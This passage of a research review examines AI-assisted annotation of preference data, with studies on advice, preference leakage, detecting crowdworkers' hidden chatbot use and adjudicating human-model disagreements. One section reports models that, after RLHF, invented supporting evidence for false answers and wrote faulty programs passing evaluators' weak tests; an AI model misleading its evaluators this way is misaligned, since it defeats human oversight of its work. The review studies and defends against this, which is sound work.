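- They had to have a language model run any code in a response and check that it worked.
- They made the final judgment and remained responsible for it.

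Models also contributed before an annotator began, by writing a description of what a good response to each prompt should contain and guidelines for judging each pair of responses. For many questions with objective answers, a model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect. The annotator still read the responses, but this part of the procedure was an advice-first workflow.

Liu and colleagues call the result "human annotation". A person approved each human-verified label in their dataset, possibly after reading a model's criteria and a model's verdict, so the label doesn't show that the person reached the same preference independently.

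People verified less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Models did the rest of the selection, guided by examples of the human-verified labels.

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of responses where one is known or judged to be better, and count how often the model scores the better one higher. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven such benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times larger, averaged 73.8.

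Benchmarks whose labels came partly from AI might favour a reward model trained on AI-assisted preferences. This is less of a concern for two of the seven benchmarks. One consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. The new model agreed with 77% of these votes, compared with 64% for the earlier one. The other uses questions with checkable answers, on which the new model scored 83% and the earlier one 64%. These gains show that the procedure as a whole worked, but not how much the annotators' AI tools contributed.

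A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the tools. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team used each set to improve the same starting model.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written criteria | 72.1 |
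| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labels could be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 with all the tools probably isn't. In a related test, labels from language models without human guidance improved the score by only 0.1, so the larger gain also depended on people.

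These results support the main argument for AI assistance, that it makes labels more accurate when a question has a right answer. Few annotators can check every mathematical proof or medical claim, and Liu and colleagues found that models with tools were more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. An unaided annotator who can't follow either of two proofs may prefer the more confidently written one, and that label is poor evidence of which proof is correct, even though it is independent of any model's verdict.

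The case is weaker for subjective questions. Liu and colleagues measured several labelling methods against their verified labels. People without AI tools matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, while people and models together matched 87% and 77%. The combination gained only one percentage point on subjective questions, even though the verified labels were themselves AI-assisted, which favours any method that uses AI. A version that also showed the models similar human-labelled examples reached 93% and 84%, but it had even more access to the style of the verified labels.

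Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines make labels more consistent but reduce flexibility, and may miss minority preferences. They also noticed that the models' labels had strong biases, which differed between models.

According to the dataset's documentation, over 99% of the pairs contain a prompt or response written by a model. This figure describes the texts, not who judged them. None of the studies described here, including Liu and colleagues', audited a released dataset of human preferences to find what share of its labels came from AI. Because a person and several models may all have contributed to one label in Skywork's data, that share would be hard to define there, and undisclosed AI use is even harder to count.

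### Which kinds of help improve a rater's judgment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared giving annotators an AI assistant's conclusion with helping them reach their own. In this Google DeepMind study, crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict, and the researchers could show or hide each part.

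The study focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, so always following them would have made most raters less accurate. Separate groups of raters worked without help or with one of nine versions of the assistant.

Only the version that showed search results and selected quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved overall accuracy. On sentences where the assistant's hidden verdict was right, raters with the quotations were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. Where the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no detectable harm. The figures were 64% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

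Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 85% on the sentences the assistant got right. But on those it got wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also misled raters. Showing an argument for each verdict neither helped nor harmed, possibly because raters ignored the arguments.

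By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy overall. A tool that helps new annotators may therefore stop helping them after a few weeks.

Differences between this study and Skywork's may explain why the full set of AI tools helped most in Skywork's. Skywork's annotators could use models to run code and look things up, and the models were stronger than they were on many of the questions. Jain and colleagues deliberately chose sentences on which their assistant was weaker than people. An assistant's verdict is more likely to improve labels when the assistant is more accurate than the annotator, which a team can check on a sample with known answers.

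### Persuasive responses

A response can mislead an annotator even without a separate assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences can make this worse. They compared two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

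After RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators approved about 9 percentage points more of a language model's answers about passages, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 47% to 70%. With a reward model trained specifically for this task, that share rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

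The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model's reward depended on passing two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate the tests people wrote. It learned to produce faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

The models were small and the time limits tight, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the mechanism could operate wherever an argument is easier to believe than to check. When developers train a model on what evaluators approve, it gets better at winning approval. If they then collect new preferences on that model's responses, the labels may contain more errors, all in favour of persuasive responses.

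Annotators of preference data can make the equivalent of a blind first judgment by attempting the problem before they open the responses. They can then check the responses against their own answer or, for a program, against a few test cases they have written. Wen and colleagues showed evaluators the question and the model's argument together, so their results don't show how much a first attempt would help. A first attempt would take extra time, and it makes sense only for questions with a definite answer, which rules out tasks like writing a poem.

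For long questions, an easier version is to have annotators list what a good answer must contain. They should write the list themselves, because criteria written by a model, like Skywork's, reintroduce the model's view of the problem.

### When the automated judge is related to the model

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, and an automated judge to evaluate the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that the judge may favour the new model if the judge is related to the model that wrote the examples. They call this preference leakage. The judge and the example writer may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or both may belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT. The new model picks up the style and format of the model that wrote its training examples, and a related judge tends to rate that style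 and format more highly.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts, then used each set to train a student. For any two teachers, A and B, they compared the two students' answers and had each teacher act as judge. Write W_A for the share of comparisons that A's student wins when A is the judge, and M_A for the average of that share and the student's share when B is the judge. With the same notation for B, the leakage score is

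$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_A - M_A}{M_A} + \frac{W_B - M_B}{M_B}\right]$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student averages 50%, and the score is 20%. If the judges agree completely, the score is zero. The researchers ran the experiment with two base models as students and averaged the scores over two sets of test questions.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B as student | Qwen-2.5-14B as student |
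|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest score, 27.9%, corresponds to each judge giving its own student about 64% of the wins. Leakage increased with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model, and it affected subjective questions most.

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 don't rule out a shared bias, because the score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences, both may rate both students higher than people would, and the score would still be zero. Only a comparison with independent human preferences could reveal a bias that the two judges share.

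These models were from 2024, and the students learned from whole responses rather than preference labels. Still, AI-assisted annotation could create a similar link. If annotators consult GPT while labelling, a reward model may learn some of GPT's preferences, and a GPT judge may then favour the language model trained with that reward model. A developer could reduce this risk by recording which models annotators consulted and evaluating the final model against preferences from people who consulted none.

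### Choosing what annotators may see

Whether AI help distorts annotation depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment by applying rules the designers wrote, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public whose preferences the system should follow. The paper recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and designing each to suit the role annotators play in it.

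Suppose a company wants to compare answers about tenants' rights. Whether an answer states the law correctly is a factual question, so annotators can use search results and quoted statutes, preferably after writing down what they think the law says. Checking an answer against the company's rule against recommending particular law firms is a matter of applying instructions, and a model could point out possible violations for the annotator to check. People should decide whether the tone is respectful to someone facing eviction, because a model's verdict would replace the preference the company is trying to collect. A single question about which answer is better would mix all three judgments.

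The company can measure any remaining bias by having annotators judge a random subset of comparisons without AI help. Suppose the longer answer wins 52% of 1,000 unaided comparisons and 60% of 1,000 assisted ones. A difference of 8 percentage points would rarely arise by chance in samples this large. In Bradley–Terry terms, the longer answer's average advantage is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points, without help and ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41 points, with it, so the assistance has added about a third of a point in favour of length.

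If model assistance leads annotators to prefer longer answers, that could be an improvement, provided the longer answers contain correct legal details that unaided annotators failed to appreciate. The company can check by comparing assisted and unaided labels separately for each rating question, such as accuracy or tone. If the shift appears on accuracy, a lawyer can check a sample of the longer answers. If it appears on tone, the model's taste has probably influenced the annotators, and the company should use the unaided labels for that question.

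## Detecting model use in labels that are supposed to be human

Skywork's annotators consulted language models with permission. Crowdworkers can use them without telling anyone, and most have an incentive to because they earn a fixed sum per task.

### How common undisclosed use is

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use ChatGPT. In June 2023 they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdwork site, $1 per summary to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The classifier flagged 46% of them at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 33% at a cutoff of 98%. The headline range of 33–46% reflects only these two cutoffs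 and leaves out sampling error. With so few summaries, the true share written with ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke logs gave the classifier some support. At the stricter cutoff, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for models, so fewer workers may use models for other tasks.

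A month later, some of the same researchers repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and put the share at about a third (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. Because that figure includes anyone who had ever done so, the share of affected answers could be much smaller.

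In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether each written survey answer came from AI, and used surveys from before ChatGPT to measure false alarms. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of answers in four surveys from 2021 and 31% in three surveys from 2023 and 2024. If it caught every AI answer and its false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 26% of the later answers came from AI. This estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the 2021 surveys. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were useless as detectors because they flagged over 40% of the answers from 2021, when hardly anyone could have used a model.

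In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, and recorded what participants did on the page. They flagged people who admitted using AI and people whose copying and pasting suggested it, such as those who pasted text into the survey at least once per open question. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

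Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of model use. That 44% is a share of researchers and is weak evidence of how many answers involved a model. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to reply, and others may have missed it in their own data. Nine respondents also reported using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

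Xu and Malkin's data suggest that unusually fast completion is a poor warning sign, although nearly two-thirds of the 44 researchers had treated it as one. The participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Fully automated participants seem to be rarer. A 2026 study funded by Prolific, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found text that a person had probably not written in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The study looked for software that completes whole surveys, so it does not count people who consult a chatbot while answering. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could get into such surveys, objected that Prolific has a financial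 stake in the result and that outsiders cannot test its detector.

Since May 2025, Prolific has offered a separate check for participants who consult chatbots. It looks for more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs. In Prolific's own tests, the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers, and 98.7% of its flags were correct. The 98.7% figure depends on how common model use is. If 2% of participants use a model and the check catches all of them, nearly a quarter of the people it flags will not have used one.

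Almost all of this evidence concerns written text. Prolific's check for chatbot use covers only free-text questions, and Xu and Malkin could not tell whether the people they flagged had also used a model for the multiple-choice ones. Three leading chatbots all answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others, which suggests that many of those flagged had not used a model for these questions. A careless worker can guess faster than they can ask a chatbot, but when the task is to rank two long responses, a chatbot saves them from reading the responses. None of these studies measured how often that happens, so the rate of hidden model use in clicks and rankings is largely unknown.

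### Why text detectors fail on labels

Even with written answers, detectors perform poorly once people do more than paste in a model's raw reply. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on answers from three surveys that predate widely available language models, and on AI versions of those answers. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random AI answer as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93 when a model had written the whole answer, but only 0.64 to 0.74 when it had polished a person's words. When a model imitated one respondent throughout a survey, the best detectors averaged 0.61.

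Wang and colleagues raised that last figure to 0.75 by looking at each respondent's answers together. For example, the imitations varied too little in length and had too many optional boxes filled in.

A multiple-choice label has no style or length that could show whether the annotator or a chatbot chose it. Keystroke logs are also less useful, because the annotator has nothing to paste into the answer and can photograph the screen with a phone. A team therefore has to look for patterns across many labels. Frequent agreement with the model isn't enough to flag someone, because good annotators often agree with a good model.

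### Scoring annotators against their peers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt a method called peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with other people's when there is no answer key. Honest annotators tend to agree because they are looking at the same items. The trouble is that annotators who copy the same model agree even more. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare annotators only within groups of items to which the model gave the same label:

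1. Have the model that annotators are likely to use label the same items, or a random part of them.
2. Sort the items into groups by the model's label.
3. Within a group, give an annotator one point if their label matches a peer's label for the same item.
4. Subtract one point if the annotator's label matches that peer's label for a *different* item in the group.
5. Average the result over the items in each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

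For tasks with more than two possible labels, the method also counts two different labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose 80% of the items the model labels A are truly A. Suppose also that honest annotators are right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and that their errors are independent. As before, two such annotators give an item the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

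An honest annotator says A on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the items in this group, so honest labels for two different items match with probability 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565. The probability of a match on the same item is also 0.68, by coincidence. An honest annotator therefore scores 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115.

An annotator who always copies the model labels every item in the group A. An honest peer chooses A 68% of the time on both the same item and a different one, so the copier scores 0.68 − 0.68 = 0. The last column of the table shows the result without sorting, assuming half of all items are truly A and the model is equally accurate on both kinds.

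| Annotator and peer | Match on same item | Match on different items | Score | Score without sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.115 | 0.18 |
| Copier with honest peer | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Both copiers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Two copiers score zero after sorting, because the score measures only what annotators add to the model's label. They would otherwise look like the best annotators on the project. Someone who copies the model's label on a random half of the items scores about 0.058 when compared with an honest peer, half as much as an honest annotator would.

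The score becomes less useful as models improve. If 99% of the items labelled A are truly A, the same honest annotator scores only 0.007, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic sample. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for subjective tasks or tasks where human experts set the standard.

### When the method works and what escapes it

Zhang and colleagues prove that no form of cheating can raise the score by more than a small amount if two conditions roughly hold. First, once the team knows its own model's label for an item, the label a cheater gets from a model must add almost no information about the right answer. Second, once the team also knows the right answer, one cheater's model label must add almost no information about another's.

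They tested these conditions with five models on 3,459 social media comments, which people had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses. Both conditions generally failed, even when the team and the cheaters used the same model. A model's answers vary from run to run, so one run doesn't capture everything that two other runs have in common.

A weaker condition generally held when the team and the cheaters used the same model. Among items with the same model label, two people's labels were more closely related than a person's and a model's, or than the labels from two model runs. This is enough to protect against what Zhang and colleagues call naive cheating, where someone works honestly on some items and copies or guesses on the rest, regardless of what they would have judged themselves. A team that doesn't know which model people are using can calculate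 the score with several models and keep each annotator's lowest score.

The theory also assumes that honest human judgments and model labels are related only through the right answer. That is doubtful for judges who share a language and culture. An honest annotator who makes the same mistakes as the model adds less information beyond the model's labels and may look more like someone who copied them.

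Selective copying is hard to detect because it keeps the annotator's most informative judgments. Suppose the honest annotator in the example is confident on half of the items and right on 95% of those, but right on only 65% of the rest. If this person copies the model on the half they are unsure about, they still score 0.086, three-quarters of the honest score. An honest annotator who is right 72.5% of the time would score the same, so the team could not tell the two apart.

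More elaborate mixtures can score higher than honest work. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two annotators answer "yes" if either their own judgment or the model's is "yes", and both gain. They consider such strategies impractical. But copying when unsure requires no planning, and this report's earlier calculation of how a rational annotator uses advice suggests that annotators would do this naturally.

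Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method detects cheaters by replacing some of the real annotators with simulated ones, including some that copied GPT-4 on every item. On the AI response comparisons, the method's AUC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. On the three comment-labelling tasks, its lead was only 0.01 to 0.02. Older methods work well when cheaters are few or use different models, because their answers then differ from most other annotators' answers.

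Some of the real annotators scored below the average cheater. They may have cheated too, or they may have had difficult items or bad luck. In the worked example, with 180 items and one comparison per item, the margin of error on a score is about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap between an honest annotator and a copier. A low score is therefore a good reason to check someone's work more closely, but weak grounds for refusing payment.

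### Whether model influence has reached human forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for model influence in the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation would occur among any forecasters, since everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens. Still, people who consulted different models would have received much the same advice.

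Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had tended to move towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20). But new information could have moved people towards the truth, and the models' forecasts were often close to the truth as well. To separate the two influences, Spiro fitted this equation:

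$$\text{shift} = -0.015 + 0.061\,(\text{outcome} - \text{earlier forecast}) + 0.023\,(\text{model forecast} - \text{earlier forecast})$$

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The last coefficient measures the pull towards the models. Its estimate is 0.023, which means that a model forecast 20 percentage points above the community forecast would have raised the community forecast by about half a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with no pull.

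Spiro's results are also compatible with a pull three times as large as the estimate. The study had a statistical power of 23% for a true pull of 0.023, meaning it had a 23% chance of detecting a pull of that size. The pull would have to be at least 0.063 for that chance to reach 80%. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect a pull of 0.023 reliably, but the study's standard error implies that about 1,300 are needed.

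A larger sample would not remove the other limits. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, so the test does not measure later habits. None of the three models existed then, and ChatGPT may have given different advice from theirs. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three. And the site combines forecasts by a weighted median, which may hardly change if a minority of forecasters copy a model, even though their forecasts are no longer independent.

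Spiro also compared the crowd's errors with the models' errors by topic. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT was released (a correlation of 0.87), probably because the models had learned from the same public discussion that shaped people's views. The evidence is weak because it covers only five topics, but it suggests that resemblance to a model does not prove copying.

### Requests and technical barriers

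The best evidence on prevention comes from the second part of the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summarising task. Some workers saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy its text, and others could not copy or paste at all. The instructions either did not mention models, asked for the best possible human responses in the worker's own words, or asked workers not to use a model. The table shows the estimated share of model use.

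| Instructions | No barrier | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either barrier cut model use by about two-fifths. The estimate for each condition has a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. However, workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, even in summaries classified as human.

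Blocking copy and paste also removes evidence, so a team has to rely more on people's honesty. Veselovsky and colleagues found 31 workers with near-certain signs of model use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

After blocking copying and pasting in a survey on MTurk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model. That is far below the 84% in the unblocked survey, but they had to use different signs of model use for the two groups. About 29% of the blocked group gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% seemed to have disabled the tracking code. On Prolific, the number of flagged participants fell from four in 50 to none when participants were asked not to use AI, but this could be chance.

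Requests had a clearer effect on AI agents that operate a web browser. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told each of three agents to complete every version of the survey 30 times. The request cut Claude's completions from 17 to zero and Perplexity's from 21 to seven. Gemini refused every time, even without the request. Blocking copy and paste stopped Perplexity completely but did not hinder Claude. Agents change quickly, so a team should repeat this test with current ones before relying on it.

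For clicks and rankings, blocking copying might still discourage people from pasting the item into a chatbot, but they can photograph the item instead. No one has tested how much blocking reduces copying on such tasks.

### Supervised sessions, pay and planted items

A supervisor who can see the annotator and the screen can prevent most hidden use. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) recommend live sessions among other measures, but report no measured effect for them and warn that recording people raises privacy concerns. Their own Prolific study shows the limits of remote barriers. In a pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. The team blocked copying and pasting in the main study and added tests for automated participants, but a few people who passed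 every check still submitted identical nonsense.

A team that can't supervise every annotator can supervise a sample and use it to estimate copying among the rest. Suppose supervised annotators agree with the model on 70% of items and similar remote annotators agree on 76%. The copying formula used earlier gives an estimate that remote annotators copied about (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 20% of their labels. With 1,000 labels from each group, the plausible range is about 7% to 33%. The team can use this estimate to judge whether the remote labels are fit for testing the model, but not to identify who copied.

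There is less evidence on pay. Two of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey thought that fair pay, meaningful tasks or realistic time limits would reduce model use, but none of the studies here varied pay to test this. Xu and Malkin paid about $15 an hour on both sites and still found suspected use of 8% on one and 84% on the other, so decent pay is evidently not enough to prevent it. Doubling the length of the Prolific survey and raising pay to match did not increase suspected use.

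Another remedy is to plant items that models are known to get wrong. Rilla and colleagues suggest altered reasoning puzzles and visual illusions, but warn that an item that fools one model may not fool another. Xu and Malkin compared the answers that suspected model users and other participants gave to open questions. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 35% of the suspected users named someone from science, compared with under 1% of the others. When asked the shape of a red ball, most suspected users said "sphere" or "spherical", while most others said "round" or "circle". Xu and Malkin identified the suspected users mainly by their pasting, so these rates still need testing on people whose model use is certain.

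For multiple-choice labels, the planted items need a clear answer that people usually get right and the model gets wrong. Suppose a team hides ten of them among the ordinary items, and unaided annotators give the model's wrong answer 15% of the time. If the team flags anyone who gives the model's answer on six or more planted items, it will flag about one unaided annotator in 700 and everyone who copies every label. It will also catch 57% of those who copy a random half. It will catch few people who copy only when unsure, because the planted items are easy for them. The team must check the items against current models before each use. It must also leave them out when scoring the model, because it chose them for being items the model gets wrong.

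### What to do with suspicious labels

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 57% excluded the affected answers from at least some of their data, and 14% kept them without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to report how they filtered their data and to compare results with and without the suspicious answers.

When human labels are used to test a model, removing annotators because they agree with the model lowers its score, even if all of them were honest. A team can avoid this by excluding people on evidence that does not depend on their ordinary labels, such as answers to planted items or records of copying, and by setting the threshold for exclusion before it calculates the model's accuracy.

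## Comparing and combining the judgments once both are recorded

After removing the labels it can't trust, a team has two locked sets of answers, one from people and one from the model. It can compare them to test the model, or combine them to try to get more answers right than either set has alone.

### What to report after the reveal

A team that shows annotators the model's answers should report how often annotators agreed with the model beforehand, how often they agreed after revising, how many changes went in each direction, and how many of those were correct. Suppose annotators answer 500 yes/no questions and agree with the model on 390 of them, or 78%. After seeing the model's answers, they switch to its answer on 44 of the other 110, which raises agreement to 87%. An adjudicator who doesn't know which answers came from the model then decides all 110 original disagreements.

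| Annotator's response to the model's answer | Model was right | Annotator was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to it | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Kept their own | 28 | 38 | 66 |
| Total | 58 | 52 | 110 |

Only the 78% tests the model, because the 87% includes 44 answers that the annotators took from it.

After seeing the model's answers, the annotators corrected 30 errors and introduced 14, so their accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points. They adopted the model's answer on 52% of the disputed items where the model was right and on 27% of those where it was wrong. If the team reported only the net gain of 16 items, these annotators would look the same as a group that made 16 changes, all of them correct. Annotators may also abandon an answer they shared with the model, for example after reading a poor explanation, and the team should count those changes too.

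Blind agreement between a model and human annotators is easier to interpret when compared with blind agreement between two annotators. If two annotators working separately agree on 76% of items, a model that agrees with them on 78% is about as close to them as they are to each other.

A disagreement doesn't show who made the mistake. In the table, a team that counted every disagreement as the model's error would be wrong 58 times out of 110. For yes/no questions with independent errors, the share of disagreements in which the model is right is

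$$\frac{p_{AI}(1-p_H)}{p_{AI}(1-p_H) + p_H(1-p_{AI})}$$

where p_H is the person's accuracy and p_AI is the model's. If the person is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the model is right in 63% of their disagreements.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared three-person committees of crowdworkers with a Claude Sonnet model on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. Only the model was right on 15.5%, and only the committee on 12.7%, so when exactly one side was right, it was the model 55% of the time. The committees were right where the model was wrong relatively often on questions about deception, but seldom on bias and fairness. Both sides were wrong on 22% of the questions. Adjudicators therefore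 need the option of rejecting both answers, because they can't fix these items by choosing between them.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

In the usual arrangement, a person who disagrees with the AI's advice also decides whether to follow it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment is final.

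The result is the same as a majority vote between two people and the AI, but the second person works only on disputed cases. For yes/no questions, with equally accurate people and independent errors, the tree's accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker picks the correct answer.

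With AI advice, the outcome depends on how people respond to an answer that contradicts their own. Write a_right for the share of correct opposing advice that they adopt and a_wrong for the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. If people never change an answer that the AI shares, their accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-a_{\text{wrong}}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,a_{\text{right}}$$

Suppose again that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Out of 100 cases, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. Only the person is right on 14, and only the AI is right on 24. The tree therefore needs a tie-breaker on 38 cases. The tie-breaker gets 70% of those right, or 26.6, which brings the total number of correct cases to 82.6.

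In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and wrong opposing advice 20% of the time. At those rates, an advised person in the example keeps 11.2 of the 14 answers that only they got right, and corrects 8.2 of the 24 that only the AI got right. The advised person therefore gets 75.4 answers right in total, compared with 70 for the person alone and 80 for the AI. To match the tree without adopting more wrong advice, people would have to adopt correct advice about 64% of the time.

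Simply following the AI more often would not be enough. Someone who adopted all of its advice would score 80. To do better than that, people have to distinguish good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues measure this ability with a quantity from signal detection theory, the standard method for studying how well people tell a signal from noise:

$$d' = z(a_{\text{right}}) - z(a_{\text{wrong}})$$

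Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and d′ is zero if people adopt good and bad advice equally often. Adoption rates of 34% for good advice and 20% for bad advice give a d′ of about 0.4, while rates of 64% and 20% give about 1.2. The tree avoids this difficulty because the tie-breaker only has to answer the original question, not assess anyone's advice.

### What happened in ten datasets

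Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors had judged skin lesions and colonoscopy videos, and other participants had judged deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the risk that offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared the tree's decisions with those of people who had seen the AI's advice.

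The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and in four datasets it could be due to chance.

In five of the studies, the same people had worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could compare gains by skill. The tree was more accurate than advice by 8 points for the weakest third of participants, 3.2 points for the middle third and 1.9 points for the strongest third. Weak performers did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tie-breaker was strong, but 1 point worse when the tie-breaker was also weak. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and reserve its best specialists for the disputed ones.

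The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

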